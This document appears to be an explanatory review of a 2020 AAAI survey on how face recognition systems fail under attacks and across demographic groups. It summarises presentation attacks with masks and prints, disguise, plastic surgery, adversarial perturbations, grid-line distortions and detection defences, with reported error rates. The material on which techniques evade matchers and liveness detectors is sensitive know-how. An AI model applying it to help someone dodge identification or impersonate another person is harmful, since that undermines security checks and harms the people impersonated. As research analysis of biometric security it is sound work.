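# "On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias" (Singh, Agarwal, Singh, Nagpal and Vatsa, AAAI 2020)

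## The paper, its definition of robustness and its research agenda

Face recognition software recognises people from images of their faces. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passport photographs and helps police search for suspects. It works very well on good photographs. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches through a mugshot database of 12 million people. Accuracy falls sharply when the photographer can't control the conditions or the subject doesn't cooperate.

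In *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) survey how face recognition systems fail. They cover deliberate attacks and lower accuracy for some groups of people than for others. They attribute both problems to the same weakness, poor handling of variation in the input.

The paper accompanied a talk at AAAI-20, the February 2020 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in New York. It fills seven pages of the proceedings (volume 34, number 9, pages 13583 to 13589), and AAAI lists it under "Summary Talks" in the Senior Member Presentation Track. Goldsmith (2019), in *AAAI Senior Members Track*, a call for submissions, described a summary talk as broadly covering a well-developed body of research or an important new area. Douglas (2019), in *Last Week to Apply for the Blue Sky Ideas AAAI-20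 Senior Member*, contrasted the track's "big picture view" with regular papers, which may focus on a single contribution. The survey accordingly reports no new experiments and takes its figures from earlier publications.

The track's rules required a senior member to be first author and give the talk, which suggests that Richa Singh filled that role. Mayank Vatsa is last author. Both earned doctorates at West Virginia University and are professors at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur. Singh works on pattern recognition, machine learning and biometrics. Her 2008 dissertation dealt with covariates in face recognition, which are changes in a face or an image that are unrelated to the person's identity. According to his IIT Jodhpur staff profile, Vatsa's subjects include computer vision and biometrics, and he contributed to the standards for Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

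Much of the work the paper surveys is by its own authors. Of the 65 entries in the reference list, 27 have both Singh and Vatsa as authors, and none has only one of them. The format partly encourages this, because Goldsmith's call expected summary talks to also include results "obtained by researchers other than the speaker", which assumes that speakers will present their own. Five of the eight works cited on disguise are theirs, as are five of the eight on plastic surgery, but only one of the seven on bias. The pages on physical attacks are therefore written by people who did much of the research they describe, while the pages on bias rely mostly on other people's findings.

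### How a face recognition system reaches a decision

A detector finds the face in a camera's picture and usually rotates, crops and shrinks it to a small square. A feature extractor then turns the square's pixels into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, a template or an embedding. A comparator takes two of these vectors and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has chosen, the system declares a match. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes the same sequence of detection, feature extraction and comparison, so the outline has not changed since the survey appeared.

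In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian faces, the researchers gave a neural network face images of 112 by 112 pixels. The network returned 512 numbers for each face, and the researchers compared two faces by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of one person produce nearly parallel vectors, while photographs of different people produce vectors that point in different directions.

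A similarity score is not a probability, and the National Academies note that each developer uses a private scale, often 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 but in one case 0 to 19,000. They also warn that a score may be low because the photographs show different people or because one of them is a bad photograph of the same person. They describe the network's task as ignoring "nuisance" variation, such as lighting, expression and head position, while keeping whatever distinguishes the individual.

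Face verification is the task of deciding whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner. Identification is a search for one face among many stored ones. Two rates describe how well a system verifies at a given threshold:

- The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of comparisons between different people whose score reaches the threshold, so that the system wrongly accepts them.
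- The genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of same-person comparisons whose score reaches the threshold, so that the system rightly accepts them. The survey uses its other name, true acceptance rate.

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 comparisons between different people and 10,000 comparisons of people with themselves, all at the same threshold. If the FAR is 1 percent and the GAR is 95 percent, the system makes 100 false matches, correctly accepts 9,500 genuine matches and wrongly rejects 500. A higher threshold reduces false matches but also rejects more genuine users, so a GAR means little without the FAR at which the tester measured it.

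A FAR of 1 percent is lax by the field's standards. NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, suggests one false match in 10,000 as a good setting for unlocking a phone, which would mean a single false match in the example above. NIST's own verification tests are stricter, with limits of one false match in 100,000 or one in a million, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. At those settings, the 10,000 comparisons would usually produce no false matches. The survey gives a FAR for some results but only an accuracy or a drop in accuracy for others, so many of its figures are not directly comparable.

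The problems in the survey all show up in these two rates. An attacker attempting impersonation (passing for someone else) needs a comparison between two different people to score above the threshold. An attacker attempting obfuscation (avoiding recognition) needs a comparison between two images of the same person to score below it. A system is biased when its error rates at the same threshold differ between groups.

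### Robustness and singular points

Singh and colleagues define the robustness of a face recognition algorithm as "its ability to handle intentional and unintentional variations in the input space". The input space is the set of all images the algorithm might receive. Intentional variation comes from an adversary who wants unauthorised access. Unintentional variation has no such aim, and the paper's examples are accidental occlusion of the face, plastic surgery to correct a disease, and differences in ethnicity and gender.

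The last example makes the definition unusually wide. An unrelated paper from the same month, *Trustworthy AI* (2020), treats robustness as a question of how sensitive a system's outcome is to a change in the input. An obvious way to test this is to alter a photograph and see whether the decision changes. Ethnicity does not fit that test well, because a photograph of another person is a different input, not an altered copy of the first. Bias counts as a failure of robustness only if "variation" covers differences between people as well as changes to one person's image. The definition also does not specify how much variation an algorithm should handle, or at what FAR. It is useful for grouping problems, but a tester could not score an algorithm with it as it stands.

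Other researchers have grouped the problems differently. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, use three separate headings for recognition performance on noisy inputs, bias and fairness, and security against attack. Months after the AAAI talk, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2020) also listed "bias and fairness" and "adversarial robustness" separately in *Trustworthy AI*, a tutorial outline, although they want researchers to study the links between them. *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) surveys bias alone and traces it to stages of the system: training data, image preparation, feature extraction and final prediction.

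The 2020 survey supports treating attacks and bias together more with a drawing than with an argument. The drawing shows three people as three classes, with the boundaries a model has learned around each person's images. A few crosses lie in the gaps between the boundaries. The authors call these gaps singularities, and in their closing discussion they describe the inputs on which an algorithm is easily wrong as its "singular points". An attacker can search for such an input, while an ordinary user can land on one by accident, for example by wearing a scarf or because the model saw few faces like theirs in training. The weak spot is the same in both cases, and this idea unifies the survey.

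The drawing shows a model that sorts faces among a fixed set of known people, a simplification that matters for everything after it. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on the privacy of similarity scores, distinguishes closed-set identification, in which the person in the new image is known to be one of those enrolled, from verification, which compares a single score with a threshold. A phone or a border gate performs verification. It uses a score for two images rather than a map of classes with gaps between them, and neither face need have appeared in the model's training data.

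In verification, the closest equivalent to a singular point is a pair of images whose score is near the threshold. *UFPR-PEs* shows how such pairs become more common. On sharp frontal photographs, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs hardly overlapped. On images with heavy occlusion, low resolution or faces in profile, the same-person scores dropped so far that the two sets overlapped widely and no threshold could separate them. This drop occurred without an attacker, but an attacker who wanted to avoid recognition would aim for the same effect.

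The term "singularity" is loose in a second way. The closing discussion uses it more broadly than for the gaps in the drawing, to mean poor performance on kinds of variation absent from the training data. But an unfamiliar input can fall well inside the wrong class, rather than between two classes, and receive a high score there, which is what a good mask of another person is meant to achieve. The survey contains no formula for singular points and no procedure for finding them.

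### Attacks before capture, attacks after capture, and bias

The authors separate attacks by an outside adversary from bias, then group the attacks by when the change is introduced.

| Category | Where the variation enters | Kinds the survey covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks | Before the camera captures the image | Presentation attacks, such as printed photographs, replayed video and masks; disguise and make-up; plastic surgery |
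| Digital attacks | After capture, before the image reaches the recognition algorithm | Adversarial attacks; morphing, retouching and tampering |
| Bias | Nowhere in particular: the people themselves differ | Race, skin tone, gender and age |

A presentation attack shows the camera something false. Morphing blends or splices two people's faces into one image. Adversarial attacks add a perturbation, a change computed to make the model make a mistake and often too small for a person to notice. The survey divides attacks into physical and digital, and treats adversarial attacks as one branch of the digital group.

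The examples do not divide cleanly by intent, although the word "attack" suggests that intent separates the first two rows from the third. The paper lists plastic surgery to correct a disease as an unintentional variation and "intentional plastic surgery" as a physical attack. An impostor can use sunglasses, hats and scarves, but the authors note that people also wear them with no intention of fooling a camera. The digital categories also include changes that need not be meant to fool a recognition system. The subsection on adversarial attacks covers blur, poor contrast and random noise, which any cheap camera can produce, and the subsection on morphing covers the retouching of portraits for fashion and beauty advertising.

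The cases differ in where in the system the change happens, which tells a defender where to look: at the camera for a mask, and in the image file for a perturbation. Bias does not fit this scheme because it means unequal accuracy, whatever the cause. The categories can therefore overlap. If blur lowers accuracy for everyone, but most for one group, it belongs in the second row because of where it occurs and in the third because of its effect.

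### The research agenda

The first two recommendations below come from the end of the paper's subsection on presentation attacks, the next two from the end of its subsection on adversarial attacks, and the last two from its final discussion.

1. Researchers should build presentation attack detection (PAD) that itself resists attack. PAD is a check, separate from face matching, that tries to tell a live face from a presentation attack. An attacker can fool the check as well as the matcher, and it often fails on attacks unlike those in its training data.
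2. They should build universal detectors, each able to handle several types of presentation attack.
3. They should find out why adversarial examples exist. Here the authors cite a 2019 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, whose title calls such examples "a natural consequence of test error in noise".
4. They should develop robust defences. The reference at this point is to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who in 2018 warned of defences that give a false sense of security. The final discussion repeats the call and widens it from adversarial attacks to face recognition as a whole.
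5. They should devise a way to compute an algorithm's level of robustness, and this measure should also reveal whether the algorithm would behave in a biased way.
6. They should assemble new databases and test protocols that identify the singular points of face recognition algorithms.

The authors also call more generally for removing bias from face recognition models and reliably detecting deepfakes, the realistic fake faces that neural networks generate, but they propose no method for either. Of the six specific items, only the robustness measure explicitly connects the two halves of the survey, because a single assessment would have to measure both an algorithm's weakness under attack and its unequal accuracy across groups. The authors do not say what it would compute.

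## Physical attacks: masks, disguises and plastic surgery

The physical attacks that Singh and colleagues survey differ in how much of the attacker's real face remains visible. A printed photograph or a full mask hides all of it, sunglasses and make-up hide part of it, and surgery leaves nothing artificial in view. A check for a live face can therefore detect a mask but not surgery.

### Presentation attacks: from printed photographs to silicone masks

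The first public database of printed-photo attacks appeared in 2010, and others soon followed. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a detection contest, describes two of these databases. Print-Attack has 200 genuine and 200 attack videos of 50 people. Replay-Attack has 1,300 clips, including attacks that use printed photos, phone screens and tablet screens. These flat media leave visible traces. Paper loses the fine texture of skin, and a camera pointed at a screen often records moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when two fine grids overlap. Three-dimensional masks leave neither trace, and soft ones also move with the wearer's mouth and cheeks.

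Manjani, Tariyal and colleagues, including Singh and Vatsa, built what they call the first database of silicone-mask attacks in *Detecting silicone mask-based presentation attack via deep dictionary learning* (2017). The 130 videos came from the web, so background, lighting and picture quality vary widely. According to *MixNet for Generalized Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020), 65 show masks and 65 show real faces, and men appear in 59 of the mask videos but 43 of the real ones. A detector could gain some accuracy on this set by treating female faces as real.

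The team's detector stacked several levels of dictionary learning, which describes an image as a combination of patterns learned from examples. Singh and colleagues report that its error was 6 percent lower than the best rival's on familiar data and at least 17 percent lower on unfamiliar data. They don't say whether these are percentage points or proportions of the rival's error. If a rival's error were 30 percent, a cut of 17 points would leave 13 percent, while a proportional cut would leave about 25. They probably mean points, because Singh and Vatsa express differences that way in their other mask study of 2017. Either way, the survey omits the error rates, so readers can't tell how many masks went undetected.

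In the other study, *Face Presentation Attack with Latex Masks in Multispectral Videos*, Agarwal, Yadav and colleagues (2017) filmed ten people with and without ten masks, using a phone camera for visible light, a Kinect sensor for near-infrared and a small thermal camera. Seven masks were latex and three were flat paper masks with eye holes, which the survey wrongly describes as hard resin. Of the 1,350 videos, 1,200 show a mask.

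They first tested whether a mask hides its wearer from a face matcher, then whether existing detectors could detect the mask. Both results are equal error rates, the error rate at the threshold where the false accept and false reject rates are equal. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Camera | Matcher error, bare faces | Matcher error, masked faces | Best mask detector's error |
|---|---|---|---|
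| Visible light | 10.0% | 44.9% | 29.2% |
| Near-infrared | 26.7% | 44.5% | 42.0% |
| Thermal | 48% | 51% | 10.8% |

In visible light, masks reduced a commercial matcher's performance to little better than chance. The thermal matcher, a simple texture comparison, performed at about chance even on bare faces, so its result is almost no evidence of how masks affect matching. The test covered only obfuscation, since nobody wore a mask of another enrolled person, and it didn't measure how easily a mask lets someone impersonate a chosen target.

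Detection worked best on thermal images, probably because latex covers warm skin. The researchers filmed at temperatures between −15 and 15 °C, which might have exaggerated the contrast, but their best thermal detector was about as accurate indoors (89.9 percent) as outdoors (88.8 percent). However, the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and a mask warms up when someone wears it for longer. The poor near-infrared result may be due more to the equipment than to the masks. The Kinect's pictures were so bad in daylight that the team used it only indoors. In *Detecting Presentation Attacks From 3D Face Masks Under Multispectral Imaging*, Liu and Kumar (2018) used neural networks rather than hand-designed texture features and found the opposite ranking, with near-infrared ahead of visible light.

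### Why detectors fail on new attacks

Developers usually train a detector on images of live faces and images of attacks, and it learns whatever features separate the two. If every attack is a screen replay, moiré patterns may be enough to tell them apart. A silicone mask produces no moiré pattern, so that detector may confidently class it as live. The detector can also rely on accidental differences between the two sets, such as the camera, the background or the identities of the people in the attack images. Singh and colleagues call a test on unfamiliar attacks or data "open-set".

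The usual measure for such tests is the average classification error rate (ACER):

ACER = (share of attacks accepted as live + share of live faces rejected as attacks) / 2

In *DINO-VPT*, Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on attack types included in training and on types withheld from it. The ACER of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, rose from 1.35 percent to 34.60 percent on the withheld types. *Deep learning models for robust facial liveness detection* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy, from above 95 percent to below 50 percent on unseen attack types. Three of the survey's authors showed in 2019 that PAD itself can be attacked.

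### Disguise and make-up

The AR Face dataset of 1998 contains photographs of 126 people, some of them in sunglasses or a scarf. By 2009 an algorithm had reached almost 95 percent accuracy on it. The photographers controlled the conditions and used the same few accessories throughout, which made the problem easier than it is on a street. Singh and colleagues describe a 2014 algorithm that handled such disguises by locating the disguised regions of the face and comparing only the others.

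Several of the survey's authors helped create a harder test, Disguised Faces in the Wild, in 2018. Its 11,157 images of 1,000 people include ordinary photographs, disguised ones and photographs of impersonators (other people who look like the subject). A 2019 competition added plastic surgery and bridal make-up. The leading entries did well at lenient thresholds, but at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0 percent the submissions accepted fewer than 10 percent of genuine pairs.

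Both results can be true of the same system. Suppose a tester compares 10,000 pairs of different people, and 9,999 pairs score below 0.5 while one good impersonator scores 0.9. At a FAR of 0.01 percent, which permits one false match, the threshold can stay at 0.5. At 0 percent it must rise above 0.9, so the system rejects every genuine pair scoring between 0.5 and 0.9. A single mislabelled photograph could have the same effect, and adding more pairs of different people to the test can raise the threshold but never lower it.

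The figure of under 10 percent is therefore a poor guide to how these systems perform for ordinary users. It is more relevant to the high-security buildings Singh and colleagues have in mind, where an attacker would choose the best available impersonator rather than a random stranger.

Impersonators were the hardest subset in both the 2018 and 2019 competitions. The survey doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is that a network has to disregard changes in hair, make-up and accessories to recognise a disguised person. The more it disregards, the fewer differences remain to separate that person from a lookalike. Raising the match threshold keeps out the lookalike but also rejects the disguised person, whose score is already low.

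### Plastic surgery

Plastic surgery can permanently change the nose, eyes, lips, ears or bone structure, so a person's new photographs may no longer match the old ones. In 2010 a team led by Richa Singh released a dataset with photographs of 900 people before and after surgery. Several later methods compare faces region by region, so the unaltered parts can still support a match. Another method, from 2015, first detects whether a face has had surgery, with almost 98 percent accuracy.

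Recognising someone after plastic surgery is harder than detecting that they have had it. In the 2019 disguise competition, baseline deep-learning systems correctly verified around 50 percent of surgery pairs at a FAR of 0.01 percent, the rate NIST suggests for unlocking a phone. At that setting, a phone would have rejected its owner in about half of these comparisons until it stored a new picture. These systems were not the best entries, and the survey gives no matching figure for people who had not had surgery. Some of the errors may come from ageing or poor photographs.

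The survey's category of "intentional plastic surgery" is a poor way to identify attacks, because nearly all patients choose their surgery and few are thinking about face recognition. The subsection on surgery calls it a "covariate" and mentions no one using it to deceive a system. On that evidence, surgery belongs with ageing and weight gain as ordinary variation, although a fugitive could use it to avoid recognition.

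When a matcher fails to recognise someone after plastic surgery, the error is the same whatever the patient's motive. An honest patient can correct it by enrolling a new photograph, but a fugitive won't, and presentation attack detection (PAD) can't flag the surgery because the face is real.

### One detector for every attack

The survey called for universal detectors that cover several types of presentation attack. Researchers have since widened the goal to a single model that also detects digital attacks such as deepfakes. Ma and colleagues organised a contest on this task for ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference. Their dataset has 18,250 live videos of 2,875 people and 679,097 fake videos, covering 14 physical and 40 digital kinds of attack. Teams trained their models on relatively simple attacks, and the organisers tested the models on more advanced ones.

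Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final, with ACERs ranging from 0.144 percent for the winner to 32.81 percent for the last finalist. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of a team from the company ID R&D, which came fourth with 2.10 percent. ACER is the average of two error rates, so 2.10 percent could mean that the detector missed 2.1 percent of attacks and rejected 2.1 percent of live faces, or that it missed 4.2 percent of attacks and rejected no live faces. The difference would matter to a bank.

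This model was trained on digital attacks alone, so every physical attack in the test was new to it. The team had only 839 live training images against 21,528 attack images, and worried that the model would learn which people appeared only in the attacks. They therefore used face recognition to pair each attack image with the most similar live image, and discarded the attack image if the similarity was too low. This removed all 231 physical attacks, which were prints, replays and cutouts.

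That is good evidence that a detector can generalise, though the method was sensitive to its similarity cut-off. On the validation data, which the team used to choose the cut-off, the ACER was 1.08 percent at 0.90, 7.69 percent at 0.89 and 5.94 percent at 0.91. The low error on the hidden test shows that the chosen cut-off also worked on that dataset, but a buyer with different cameras and customers might need to find the right one again.

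The contest's ranking also doesn't show which detector would work best in practice. The third-placed team, with 0.53 percent, compared the test images as a group with 13 known live faces and labelled the 100 closest as live. A phone or a bank couldn't use this method because it has to judge each face as it arrives.

The winning team combined fine image texture with the broader visual content captured by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. *A Generalizable Face Security Detection Method via Unified Texture and Semantic Feature* describes a contest entry of this design and explains that texture helps expose synthetic images, while CLIP's features help detect 3D masks.

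Combining the two tasks is difficult because their clues differ. A replay may show reflections and moiré patterns, while a digital forgery may show only small inconsistencies between pixels. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*, argue that the two tasks conflict when a model learns one shared representation for both. They separated the tasks during training, but still had an ACER of 28.09 percent on a subset of the contest's dataset. They split the data differently from the contest, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the winner's, but it shows how much results on the same dataset can vary.

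Gallin-Martel and colleagues report the strongest results for unseen attacks. Their detector had an ACER of 0.07 percent on familiar types and 0.63 percent when they withheld either all physical or all digital attacks from training. The error of most rival detectors rose to between 10 and 44 percent. However, their method creates imitations of the missing attacks during training. It distorts the colours of live photographs to mimic prints, adds moiré patterns to mimic screens and warps faces to mimic digital forgeries. Without these imitations, the error on withheld attacks was 16.55 percent. The only rival with an error below 2 percent on withheld attacks also trained on simulated ones. The technique is useful against attacks that a developer can anticipate, but offers less assurance against others.

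Changing the dataset hurt this detector's accuracy more than changing the attack type did. When the researchers trained it on three older collections of prints and replays and tested it on a fourth, its average error was 9.71 percent. A much larger model that combines images and language had an error of 1.33 percent on the same test, so the problem is solvable, at least for flat attacks.

Detectors still make substantial errors when attacks are more varied. In *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 10 ways of generating attacks and tested it on 30. Adding written descriptions of the flaws in each training image reduced the average classification error rate (ACER) to 12.30 percent, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the alternatives.

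Soft masks, which older detectors handled poorly, are largely missing from these tests. The physical attacks in Gallin-Martel and colleagues' main test were prints and replays. The contest's dataset includes transparent, plaster and resin masks, but its organisers list none made of silicone or latex. In *MS-MFAD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the dataset behind Jiang and colleagues' detector for lacking mask attacks. Their own detector covers 16 attack types, including masks. When they tested it against adversarial changes aimed at the detector itself, its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percent, which is encouraging for the survey's other goal of PAD that resists attack.

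## Digital attacks: adversarial changes, morphing and retouching

A digital attack alters the image after capture, so the attacker must get the altered file to the matcher. This is hard when a phone takes its own picture, but much easier when people upload a photograph, post one online or submit one with a passport application.

### Adversarial perturbations

A neural network's output depends on every pixel. A tiny change to one pixel hardly affects it, but thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way can move it a long way, while a person still sees the same photograph. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that meets two conditions:

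D(x, x′) is small, and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

Here D measures the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, c(x′) is the label the network gives x′, and c*(x) is the true label. One limit in their tests let each pixel change by at most about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Face verification has only two labels, "same person" and "different people", so a perturbation succeeds when it moves the similarity score across the threshold.

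Attackers usually find such changes with the network's gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. A white-box attacker has access to the network and can calculate the gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks that access, so they often calculate the change on a substitute network and hope it also fools the target. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2019 attack that shifted facial landmarks instead of adding noise and succeeded against leading networks more than 98 percent of the time.

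### Five simple distortions

The survey's main evidence on adversarial attacks comes from its authors' own group. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) asked whether an attacker needs a calculated perturbation. They tried five distortions that require no knowledge of the network: thin black grid lines, noise in scattered pixels, and black patches over the forehead and brows, the eyes, or the beard area.

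They tested four neural networks and a commercial matcher that didn't use deep learning. The images came from two databases of frontal photographs, MEDS (858 images of 518 people) and PaSC (4,688 images of 293 people). They distorted a random half of each database. The table gives the genuine accept rate (GAR), in percent, at a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 percent.

| System | MEDS, unaltered | MEDS, grid lines | MEDS, eyes covered | PaSC, unaltered | PaSC, grid lines | PaSC, eyes covered |
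|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 24.1 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 16.4 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| VGG-Face | 78.4 | 50.3 | 10.9 | 54.3 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| LightCNN | 89.3 | 80.1 | 26.7 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| L-CSSE | 89.1 | 81.9 | 27.3 | 61.2 | 43.1 | 39.1 |

The VGG-Face figures for unaltered images are doubtful. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the study, gives the same scores for distorted images but lower scores for unaltered ones, 60.1 percent on MEDS and 31.2 percent on PaSC. With those figures, grid lines lower VGG-Face's score by 9.8 points on MEDS, not 28.1, and by 28.0 points on PaSC, not 51.1. The lower figures are probably right, because they also fit the losses on PaSC that the 2018 paper describes in its text.

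The team concluded that the networks generally lost more accuracy than the commercial matcher, except when a patch covered part of the face. That is true in percentage points, but the commercial matcher started with a lower GAR. On MEDS, grid lines reduced its GAR by 13 percent of the original value, compared with 10 percent for LightCNN and 8 percent for L-CSSE. On PaSC, the commercial matcher lost 40 percent, less than three of the networks but more than L-CSSE. The experiment shows that simple distortions can greatly reduce the accuracy of neural networks, but it does not show that older methods are consistently more robust.

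If the team compared altered and unaltered images together, about a quarter of the pairs contained no alteration. At the original threshold, those pairs alone would have given VGG-Face a GAR of 15 to 20 percent on MEDS, depending on the baseline. Its GAR with the eyes covered was 10.9 percent, so the threshold must have risen to keep the FAR at 1 percent, probably because the network scores two strangers with the same black band across their faces as similar. A deployed system normally keeps its threshold fixed, so the same images might cause fewer wrongful rejections and more false matches than the table suggests.

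A standard face detector found only about 60 percent of the distorted faces, so many of these images would never have reached a matcher. A failed detection helps a fugitive evade a search as much as a failed match would, but it doesn't help an impostor who must be matched to someone else at a gate. A black band over the eyes also fails the first condition in Athalye and colleagues' definition, because it is a large change that any human operator would notice. These distortions resemble damaged or obstructed photographs more than a covert attack.

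On PaSC, the simple distortions reduced VGG-Face's accuracy about as much as two calculated attacks, DeepFool and universal perturbations. According to the journal version, the team computed the perturbations on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, and then applied them to faces. An attacker who tailored the change to a particular face would probably reduce accuracy more. The calculated attacks did less harm on MEDS, which has higher-quality images, but their effect grew as the team reduced the resolution of those images.

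### Detecting and repairing altered images

Goswami and colleagues' defence relies on the network's intermediate layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. A distorted image should produce unusual numbers in these layers, even if the final result looks ordinary. The method has four steps.

1. Run 40,000 unaltered faces through the network and average the responses at each layer.
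2. Run a new image through the network and measure how far each layer's response is from that average.
3. Give these distances to a classifier that has learned to separate altered from unaltered images. VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each image yields 20 distances.
4. If the classifier flags the image, smooth it to reduce noise, switch off the filters that distortion affects most, and compute the face's features again. A filter is a part of a layer that responds to a particular visual pattern.

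The second step uses the Canberra distance. For layer i, with response a and average response m, it is:

distanceᵢ = Σ |a_z − m_z| / (|a_z| + |m_z|)

The sum runs over every number z in the layer's output. A response of 3 where the average is 1 adds 2/4, or 0.5, and so does a response of 0.03 where the average is 0.01. The formula therefore measures relative change, so a disturbance in a weak response counts as much as a proportionally equal one in a strong response.

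The team trained the classifier on 10,000 unaltered images and 10,000 distorted ones, with 2,000 examples of each distortion, and tested it on the other two databases. Half the test images were distorted, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 68.4 percent on MEDS with LightCNN to 99.9 percent on PaSC with VGG-Face. Both figures are for grid lines, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the network and the photographs. Very bright or very dark images caused false alarms, which the team gives as one reason for the lower accuracy on MEDS.

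With VGG-Face, the detector was about 85 percent accurate on MEDS. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 of every 1,000 unaltered photographs. An operator could set it to raise fewer false alarms, and the team reports that it still caught a high share of distorted images at very low false-alarm rates.

Repair worked less well than detection. The last column below shows the share of lost GAR that repair recovered, calculated as (repaired − altered) / (unaltered − altered).

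| Network and database | Unaltered | Altered | Repaired | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3% | 41.6% | 61.3% | 41% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5% | 25.9% | 36.2% | 30% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4% | 30.5% | 40.6% | 21% |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3% | 14.6% | 24.8% | 26% |

With the journal version's starting points, the VGG-Face shares would be 34 percent on MEDS and 61 percent on PaSC. These figures make the repair look better, but the system would be no more usable, because the repaired VGG-Face still rejected about 59 percent of genuine pairs on MEDS and 75 percent on PaSC. The paper reports only the combined effect of smoothing the image and switching off filters, so it is unknown how much switching off filters, the more original step, contributed.

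The survey praises another defence from the same group much more strongly, calling it "one of the best" security mechanisms. It stores a network's layers as linked blocks, as in a blockchain, so that any tampering with them becomes visible. This protects the network's parameters, but a perturbed photograph does not change them, so the defence as the survey describes it would not stop the attacks in the rest of the subsection.

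### Attackers who know about the defence

Goswami and colleagues' 2018 tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector. The researchers fixed the five distortions in advance, and DeepFool and universal perturbations target only the recognition network. The journal version added two more calculated attacks, but all four used default settings, so none targeted the detector. An informed attacker would look for a change that fools the matcher while keeping the layers' responses close to normal. The detection rates give little indication of how often that would work.

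The survey itself cites the best-known evidence that this omission matters. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence might randomly resize the image or add a step that has no usable gradient, so the attacker's search fails even though images that fool the network still exist. By adapting the search to each defence, the team broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the broken methods was a detector.

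Goswami and colleagues' defence was not among the nine, and nothing in its design obviously obfuscates gradients, so the study doesn't prove that it would fail. But it does show that a good result against standard attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Athalye and colleagues suggest some warning signs. For instance, an attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the test was too weak.

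Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images until it classifies them correctly, held up better in that study, but accuracy under attack was still only 47 percent on a standard set of small everyday images. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe further drawbacks. Training takes longer, accuracy on ordinary photographs often falls, and the network may stay vulnerable to kinds of attack it did not train on. They classify Goswami and colleagues' method as a detection method, and note that researchers have found ways to evade many detectors. They also describe attacks that project patterns of light onto a real face, so that the adversarial change is already present when the camera captures the image.

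More recent tests confirm that the simple distortions of 2018 are still a problem. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave teams ten kinds of attack for training, then tested their systems on four, including grid lines and a similar pixel noise. Of the four, only the attack in local patches had been among the training attacks. The figures below are the shares of attacks that stopped a system from recognising a genuine user.

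| Attack | Winning system | Range over all four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lines | 71% | 54–73% |
| Pixel noise | 82% | 82–99.95% |
| Gradient-based, in local patches | 41% | 28–41% |
| Gradient-based, over several image scales | 14% | 14–41% |

The organisers calculated the gradient-based attacks on a substitute network, so these attacks had to transfer to the entrants' systems, whereas drawing grid lines requires no network. White-box attacks, calculated on the entrants' own networks, might have done far more damage. The entrants were also weak by commercial standards, with the winner having an equal error rate of 4.1 percent even on unaltered images. The results still give reason to doubt that a defence against subtle, calculated changes will also cope with crude ones. The winner's main defence was to blur each image slightly, which disrupts fine perturbations but does little about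 a black line.

In the contest's separate detection track, the best detectors identified most of the calculated attacks almost perfectly, but every detector did worse on grid lines. One scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goswami and colleagues had detected grid lines with up to 99.9 percent accuracy, but their classifier had seen grid lines in training. Unfamiliar attacks are a problem for these detectors, as they are for presentation attack detection (PAD).

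Impersonation was harder than evasion against three of the four recognition systems. The winner wrongly accepted 6 percent of impersonation attempts with the multi-scale attack, but failed to recognise the genuine user in 14 percent of evasion attempts. Evasion only requires moving the face's feature vector away from the genuine user's, while impersonation requires moving it towards a particular target.

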